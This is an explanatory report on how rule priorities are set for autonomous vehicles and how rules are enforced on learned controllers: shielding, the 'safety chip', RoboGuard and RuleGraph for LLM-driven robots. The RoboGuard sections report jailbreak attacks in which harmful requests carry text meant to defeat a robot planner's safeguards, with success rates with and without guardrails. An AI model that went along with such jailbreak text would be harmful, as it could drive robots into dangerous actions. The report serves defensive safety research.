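The rankings described so far came from engineers. *The Reasonable Crowd* (Helou, Dusi and colleagues, 2021) compared one such ranking with the preferences of 65 people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. All had driven more than 20,000 miles in North America. They watched pairs of simulated drives through the same traffic scenario and picked the more reasonable one. They gave 40,560 answers on 1,682 pairs from 92 scenarios, or about 24 answers per pair.

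People often disagreed. For 45% of the pairs, more than 90% of people made the same choice, but for 19% the majority was no larger than 70%. Experts had written a rulebook with 14 rules without seeing any answers. It left 118 pairs unranked, mostly because it did not rank passing too close to a vehicle on the left against passing too close to one on the right.

In *ScenicRules*, Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) used the same answers to test a larger rulebook. They sorted 19 rules into seven groups, such as road compliance and passenger comfort, and ranked the groups instead of the individual rules. The next table gives the share of pairs on which each method agreed with the crowd's overall preference, where guessing would score 50%.

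| Method | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Experts' rulebook, on the pairs it ranked | 78.9% |
| Grouped rulebook | 80.9% |
| Grouped rulebook with tuned thresholds | 81.8% |
| Random forest, a machine-learning model trained on the answers | 82.3% |
| Median participant | 84.1% |
| Grouped rulebook with a different order for each scenario | 86.0% |

A single fixed ranking did almost as well as the machine-learning model, so the strict order itself seems to do little harm in these scenarios. The last row is the main evidence that priorities depend on context. In one scenario, several pedestrians walk close to the car. Under the fixed ranking, the car should swerve to give them more room, but most people wanted it to hold its course because the pedestrians had caused the problem. The five-point gain is probably an overestimate, however, because the software selected each order for its agreement with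 the same answers used to score it.

The definitions of the rules also affected the results. When Chang and colleagues required only the centre of the car, rather than the whole car, to be on the correct side of the road, the rulebook's ranking changed for 69 pairs and its agreement fell by two points.

Both studies provide little evidence about the conflicts that stop real cars. The scenarios had no traffic lights, stop signs or bicycles, and other road users never reacted to the car. Helou and colleagues add that the videos didn't always make clear whether a collision had happened. Neither comparison included a rule about making progress, so the studies don't show whether people would want the car to wait behind the truck.

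*ScenicRules* is also a benchmark for driving software, with 200 generated traffic scenarios and 27 near-accidents based on Californian collision reports. Chang and colleagues ran two simple driving programs on it, with 30 variations of each scenario. The programs broke at least one rule in 77% to 99% of runs, depending on the program and the type of scenario.

### When the law allows a car to break a rule

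What people prefer and what the law allows can differ. D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues (2022), in *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles*, derive an order of priority from United States law:

1. The car keeps its duty of care to every road user. It may not breach the duty it owes to one person in order to resolve a conflict with another.
2. The car avoids imminent collisions, if necessary by breaking a traffic rule.
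3. Otherwise the car follows explicit traffic rules. Where a rule calls for judgement, the car may favour mobility if the risk is reasonable.

The second principle is based on the necessity defence, which lets a defendant admit to breaking a law but argue that there was no reasonable alternative. In Florida, for example, the danger must have been real and imminent, the defendant must not have caused it intentionally, and the harm avoided must outweigh the harm done. A judge or jury decides afterwards whether these conditions were met. Courts have also clarified individual rules. A Texas court ruled that a driver may leave a lane to avoid a fallen branch or a cyclist who has strayed from a bike lane. Such rulings apply only in the state where they are made, and few traffic cases reach an appeal court.

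D'Amato and colleagues apply their principles to a case where a pedestrian suddenly enters a two-lane road with a double yellow line. If braking can't prevent a collision and the opposite lane is empty, the car should cross the line. If another vehicle is coming, the car should stay in its lane and brake as hard as it can, even though it will hit the pedestrian. Wongpiromsarn mentions a Tesla in Romania that swerved to avoid a person who had fallen onto the road and hit an oncoming car. D'Amato and colleagues' principles would forbid that swerve if the car had detected the other vehicle.

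They would also rule out some Pareto optimal plans. In Wu and Lyu's second scenario, the car could enter the emergency lane to escape the runaway vehicle, but it could not endanger the cyclist to do so. In the first, it could not give up the pedestrian's safety to protect the ambulance.

Whether the car behind the broken-down truck may cross the line depends on how the local law is worded. If the law lets drivers cross to avoid an obstruction, the car may treat the truck as one and pass when it is reasonably safe. D'Amato and colleagues give almost the same example, with a double-parked vehicle. If the ban has no exception, the car has to wait, because no collision is imminent. The ambulance behind it doesn't change this, since the second principle covers collisions but not delays to a patient's treatment. The necessity defence may be broader than that principle. D'Amato and colleagues cite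 a Californian case about reckless driving on the way to a hospital, in which the judge wrote that nobody can be expected to bleed to death for the sake of the traffic code.

Gerdes wrote these principles with five co-authors. They reject the view he earlier put forward with Thornton, that most traffic law can be weighed against other aims. They argue that the wider legal system already determines when a driver may break a traffic rule.

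### Who sets the priorities

Developers make many of these choices by default, because someone has to enter a number before the car can drive. D'Amato and colleagues don't want developers to choose which laws to follow. They recommend that a developer who thinks a rule hinders traffic without making it safer raise this with the regulator, which leaves room for public input. The vehicle-technology company Aptiv suggests in *Structured AI and Rulebooks* that its rulebook could guide public officials. It would standardise the principles of safe driving and leave "driving style" to each manufacturer. Wongpiromsarn similarly envisages that a regulator would write the rulebook and a designer would add the risk measures. As the pavement example shows, those risk measures can decide what the car does.

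Courts can weigh the details of a case, but only after someone has complained or been hurt. Surveys can reach many people before that happens, but they can also record their prejudices. D'Amato and colleagues point to the Moral Machine, an online MIT project that asked people who should die in unavoidable crashes. American participants tended to sacrifice people who were elderly or obese or had a criminal record in order to spare others. Helou and colleagues avoided this problem by asking about driving behaviour instead of people's worth.

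### Fixed or flexible priorities

The main argument for fixed, published priorities is that they let other people predict and check what the car will do. An investigator can compare a recorded drive with the published order and find the rule that determined the car's behavior. D'Amato and colleagues add that if automated vehicles follow the traffic code strictly, lawmakers can change how the vehicles drive by changing the code, an approach that works less well with human drivers. They accept that strict compliance may slow traffic.

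The argument for flexibility is that no single order of priority suits every situation. Chang and colleagues give the example of an ambulance on a call, for which progress may matter more than staying on the correct side of the road. A car with weak brakes should put more weight on keeping its distance.

A Pareto method can also leave investigators a record of the plans it considered and the risks each one imposed. Wu and Lyu regard this as a way of explaining the car's decision. The record would show that no plan considered would have lowered one risk without raising another. But the car would have chosen its plan over the other Pareto optimal ones because it differed least from the nominal controller's inputs, and that reason is unlikely to satisfy someone the car has injured.

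Designers could combine the two approaches by publishing a separate order for each type of situation, along with the thresholds. The car would then have to recognise the situation correctly to apply the right order. The number of orders would also have to stay small. If each of the 92 scenarios in the crowd study had its own order, a regulator would have to review 92 of them, and a pedestrian in front of the car could not know which one applied.

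## Enforcing rules on learned controllers

The planners described so far work from rules and models that engineers wrote down. A controller can also learn by trial and error. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and improves its policy, which chooses an action for each situation. The reward can include penalties for breaking rules, but training maximises the average total reward, so a policy with a high average can still break a rule in a single run.

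Suppose a learned controller loses 100 points for a crash and gains 1 point per trip by taking a risky short cut. If the short cut causes a crash in 0.5% of trips, crashes take away an average of 0.5 points per trip, so the best policy takes the short cut and crashes about once in 200 trips. A larger penalty would rule out this short cut, but not one with a small enough risk. The controller may also crash many times while it is learning. Engineers therefore often add explicit rules that can override a learned policy.

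### Shielding

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, call such a wrapper a shield. One of their examples is a hot-water tank whose agent opens and closes the inflow valve and learns to save energy. They build the shield in four steps:

1. **Write a safety formula.** The 100-litre tank must never overflow or run dry. Whenever the valve opens or closes, it must keep the new setting for three seconds. With X for "at the next step", the rule for closing is G((open ∧ X closed) → (XX closed ∧ XXX closed)).
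2. **Describe the surroundings in an abstract model.** Between 1 and 2 litres flow in every second while the valve is open, and between 0 and 1 litre flows out. The model omits the energy use, which the agent learns for itself.
3. **Find the winning region.** Software combines the formula and the model into a game against the environment, as in reactive synthesis. The winning region contains every state from which the controller can obey the formula forever, whatever the environment does.
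4. **Filter the actions.** At each step, the shield permits only actions that are certain to lead to another state in the winning region.

For the tank, the resulting shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. Three seconds of maximum inflow with no outflow add 6 litres, so a tank at 93 litres reaches 99 at most, but one at 94 could fill up. The shield also lets the valve close only if the tank holds at least 4 litres, because the tank could lose 3 before the valve may open again.

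A shield can give the agent a list of permitted actions to choose from, or it can wait for the agent's choice and replace it if it is unsafe. A shield that replaces actions must stay in place after training, because the finished policy may still choose unsafe ones. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield blocks an action only if the model allows some course of events that would then lead to a violation. A vaguer model therefore gives a stricter shield. If engineers knew only that the inflow was at most 5 litres per second, the shield would have to forbid opening the valve above 84 litres.

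In one simulation, a car had to learn to drive round a block without hitting the walls. The shield took two seconds to compute. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded car, which was still crashing at the end of training.

### When no safe action remains

By definition, the shield has at least one safe action to choose from in every state of the winning region. It can lack one only if the system starts outside the region or the model is wrong.

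For some specifications the region is empty, so no shield exists. If the tank's inflow could drop to 0.5 litres per second while one litre per second flowed out, no valve setting could stop the tank from eventually running dry. The region is also empty in the blocked lane under the clearance, line and progress rules. Without the ten-second deadline, a shield exists, but the car never gets past the truck.

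If the model is wrong, the shield can fail silently. The shield only has to work in surroundings that match the model, so Alshiekh and colleagues count any event that the model rules out as a win for the controller, which is a form of vacuous satisfaction. In the tank example, the software merges all such cases into a single "paradise state" that permits every action. If a leak drained the tank faster than the model allows, the shield could enter this state and would then stop making the agent open the valve.

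### Robots that follow instructions in English

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, can turn a request such as "put the salmon in the fridge" into a list of robot actions. An engineer can add safety rules to the model's instructions, but the model doesn't reliably follow them.

*Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman and colleagues, 2023) enforces the rules outside the model that plans the task. An LLM translates each English rule into LTL, an expert checks the formula, and software combines the formulas into one automaton. The planning model then proposes one action at a time. If an action would break a rule, the "safety chip" blocks it and returns an explanation, and the model tries again.

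They tested this on 20 simulated household tasks with one to five rules each. One set of tests had only rules about the order of visiting rooms, and the other had more varied rules about objects. The table gives the share of runs in which the robot completed its task and the share in which it broke no rule.

| Planner | Rooms: task done | Rooms: rules kept | Objects: task done | Objects: rules kept |
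|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM without the rules | 90% | 38% | 94% | 30% |
| LLM with the rules in English | 100% | 56% | 100% | 56% |
| Safety chip, formulas unchecked | 76% | 84% | 88% | 94% |
| Safety chip, formulas checked by experts | 98% | 100% | 98% | 100% |

The 100% figures are not very surprising, because the same automaton blocks actions and defines what counts as a violation. The third row is more informative because it shows that translation errors made the robot break some rules and also stopped it from completing tasks it could have done.

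Yang and colleagues also ran two tasks with up to ten rules on a real four-legged robot. When they gave the LLM the rules in English, the robot obeyed all of them in 34% of runs, and in none of the runs with more than five rules. With the safety chip, the robot obeyed all the rules in every run and completed its task in 98% of runs.

Their method needs an expert to check every formula. RoboGuard, which Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025) describe in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, writes its formulas while the robot works. A designer supplies a few general rules, such as "do not harm humans". A separate LLM reads these rules and the robot's current map, then writes formulas for the objects and places on the map. This LLM doesn't receive the user's request, so a malicious user can't use the request to make it drop a rule. Software then checks the planned actions against the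 formulas. If the plan breaks one, RoboGuard replaces it with a plan that satisfies them all.

The researchers tested 70 harmful requests in three kinds of environment, with more than 1,500 runs in total. Some requests contained text meant to defeat the planning model's own safeguards. Under the most effective of these attacks, 92.3% of runs had unsafe plans without RoboGuard, compared with 2.3% with it. The rate with RoboGuard rose to 5.2% when the attacker could see its internal workings. RoboGuard didn't block any of the harmless tasks. On a real wheeled robot, it stopped all 35 harmful requests.

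Later tests by other groups were less favourable. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested RoboGuard in a household simulator, where it reduced the average rate of harmful outcomes only from 47.7% to 23.9%. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 97 longer requests, most of which combined harmless tasks with one harmful one. RoboGuard let the harmful part through in 9.3% of cases, and the researchers traced every harmful plan it accepted to an incorrect formula.

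### How accurately software translates English

RoboGuard's LLM wrote one of those formulas for a request that included leaving the oven on with its door open, which is a fire hazard. The formula, G ¬switchoff(oven), means "never switch the oven off". The check worked correctly, but it approved the dangerous plan because the plan satisfied the formula.

*Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) measures how often translators get LTL formulas right. A translation counts as correct if it has exactly the same meaning as a reference formula, and software can check whether it does. For example, "visit street 5 while ensuring you never enter parking lot 2" should become ◇street_5 ∧ □¬parking_lot_2.

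Their own translator fills in templates with its answers to multiple-choice questions, such as whether the instruction forbids a place and which place that is, rather than writing the formula as text. For deeply nested formulas, it instead chooses one operator or fact at a time. Every output is therefore well-formed, though it may be the wrong formula. The translator is small enough to run on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, where it takes about a second for simpler instructions.

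| Translator | Numbered places and objects | Unfamiliar nested formulas | Commands for a mine rover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schön and colleagues | 80.0% | 66.3% | 95.4% |
| Best small LLM trained for the task | 80.1% | 52.2% | 83.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.5% | 73.3% | 96.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.0% | 74.0% | 97.2% |

The last two are large commercial models that run in data centres, and each figure for them comes from a single run. Even their best result may not be good enough for a list of safety rules. If each translation has a 97.2% chance of being correct and errors are independent, ten rules will all be translated correctly only 75% of the time. At 91% per rule, this falls to 39%.

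Automatic checks can catch some errors. The translator in *NeuroNL2LTL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) tests whether each formula is satisfiable and non-trivial, and it repairs some near misses. These tests would catch a rule that no behaviour can satisfy or that every behaviour satisfies. They wouldn't catch the error in the oven formula, because a robot can either satisfy or break it.

A person might also miss a subtler error. Yang and colleagues illustrate their translator with "don't pick up A before putting B in C", which becomes ¬grabbed(A) U in(B, C). LTL's "until" requires the robot to put B in C at some point, but the English doesn't. In a longer example, they use a weaker form of "until" without this requirement.

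Some English requirements have no clear meaning to translate. *LTLGuard* (2026), another study of translation, includes a test requirement that reads "a must always hold, but if is exceeds, it allow two timestamps to recover". The paper reports that the requirement's meaning remained unclear even with the reference formula.

### Conflicts with requests and between rules

When a user's request conflicts with a safety rule, the safety chip looks for another way to do the task. In three tests where the rules contradicted the task itself, the chip stopped the robot before it broke a rule, while two planners without the chip broke the rules.

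RoboGuard ranks safety above the user's request, using a method Ravichandran and colleagues adapted from the minimum-violation planning of Tůmová and colleagues. They describe RoboGuard as following the user's preferences as far as safety allows, but their published algorithm either accepts the whole plan or discards it. This works poorly for requests that mix harmless and harmful parts. In Taheri and colleagues' 97 cases, RoboGuard did all of the harmless part and none of the harmful part only 16.5% of the time.

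Taheri and colleagues designed RuleGraph for such requests. LLMs divide each request into parts, reject the harmful ones and set a goal from the rest. RuleGraph then makes a separate plan for each safety rule and combines the plans step by step until one plan satisfies all the rules. It handled 83.5% of the 97 requests correctly and never carried out a harmful part, though with a sample this size the true rate of carrying out harmful parts could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. RuleGraph's rules are English sentences and an LLM judges whether a plan follows them, so it offers no formal proof that the plan does.

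RuleGraph also drops any safety rule that would make a legitimate part of the request impossible. This avoids needless refusals, but it lets an LLM's judgement of what is legitimate override a safety rule.

Two safety rules can also conflict. Suppose a delivery robot is standing in an emergency exit when the alarm sounds, and the only way out of the doorway leads through a spill. The robot can't obey both "never block an exit" and "never enter a hazardous area." The next table compares how the four systems handle both kinds of conflict. The last column is based on the systems' designs because the experiments mostly tested requests that conflict with rules.

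| System | Request conflicts with a safety rule | Safety rules conflict with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Shield | blocks or replaces the unsafe action | no shield exists |
| Safety chip | blocks the action, asks for another, and stops if there is none | blocks every action |
| RoboGuard | replaces the whole plan | has no plan that satisfies all its formulas |
| RuleGraph | drops the harmful part, or drops a rule that blocks a legitimate part | revises the goal, then refuses |

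Ravichandran and colleagues prove that RoboGuard always provides a plan that satisfies its safety formulas, but such a plan can exist only if the formulas are compatible. None of the four systems ranks one safety rule above another, so the robot in the doorway would most likely stay where it is and block the exit.

In the blocked lane, RuleGraph might instead drop either the clearance rule or the line rule if it treated passing the truck as legitimate, but it has no priority order for choosing between them.

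### What the proofs assume

Even a correctly translated formula protects people only if its predicates match the world. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, the robot may not pick up a book until it has switched on the coffee machine. Once the robot touches the machine, the safety chip lets it take the book. The chip apparently treats touching the machine as switching it on, but the formula can't show whether the machine is running.

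RoboGuard likewise depends on the robot's map. In a test where someone asked the robot to collide with a person, RoboGuard initially had no rule about people because the map contained no people. It added one once the robot detected a person. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that a badly wrong map would cause safety failures.

The abstract model also has to match how the robot moves. RoboGuard's formulas refer to commands such as goto(region_2), and banning that command wouldn't necessarily stop a robot from driving through region 2 on its way to region 3. Ravichandran and colleagues also note that LTL may be unsuitable when a system's dynamics are critical to safety, such as when a robot needs time to brake.

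Checking actions one at a time can also leave a task in a dangerous state. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) lists this among the weaknesses of current enforcement methods. Suppose a robot has turned on a stove whose switch is at the back, and a rule forbids it to reach across the stove while somebody is standing there. If a person walks up, the guardrail correctly stops the robot from reaching for the switch, and the stove stays on.
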